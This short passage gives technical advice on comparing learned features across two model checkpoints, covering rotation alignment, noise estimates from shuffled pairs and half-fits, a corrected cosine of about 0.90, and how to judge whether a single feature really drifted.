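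The shuffled pairs and the half-fits suggest that noise adds only about 2 degrees of error for a typical feature. The researcher should set aside the 6% of features that can't be placed reliably from the text. The unembedding matches much better after the rotation, even though the fit never used it, so much of the movement is probably a change of basis, and the raw cosine of 0.60 exaggerates how far the features drifted.

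Retraining accounts for some of the remaining difference. Dividing 0.84 by 0.93 to correct for it gives a cosine of 0.90, or an angle of about 26 degrees. That angle is the most the researcher can attribute to real change in a typical feature, and it still includes any error that both half-fits share. The affine map's extra 0.07 suggests some stretching between the checkpoints, which the researcher should report and leave in the comparison.

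Suppose one feature has a cosine of 0.97 without the rotation and 0.80 with it. If the unembedding rows for the tokens it promotes have also barely moved in the raw coordinates, the feature probably stayed in place and the rotation lowered its cosine, even though the median is a reason to trust the aligned number. The feature shouldn't be listed as one that drifted.
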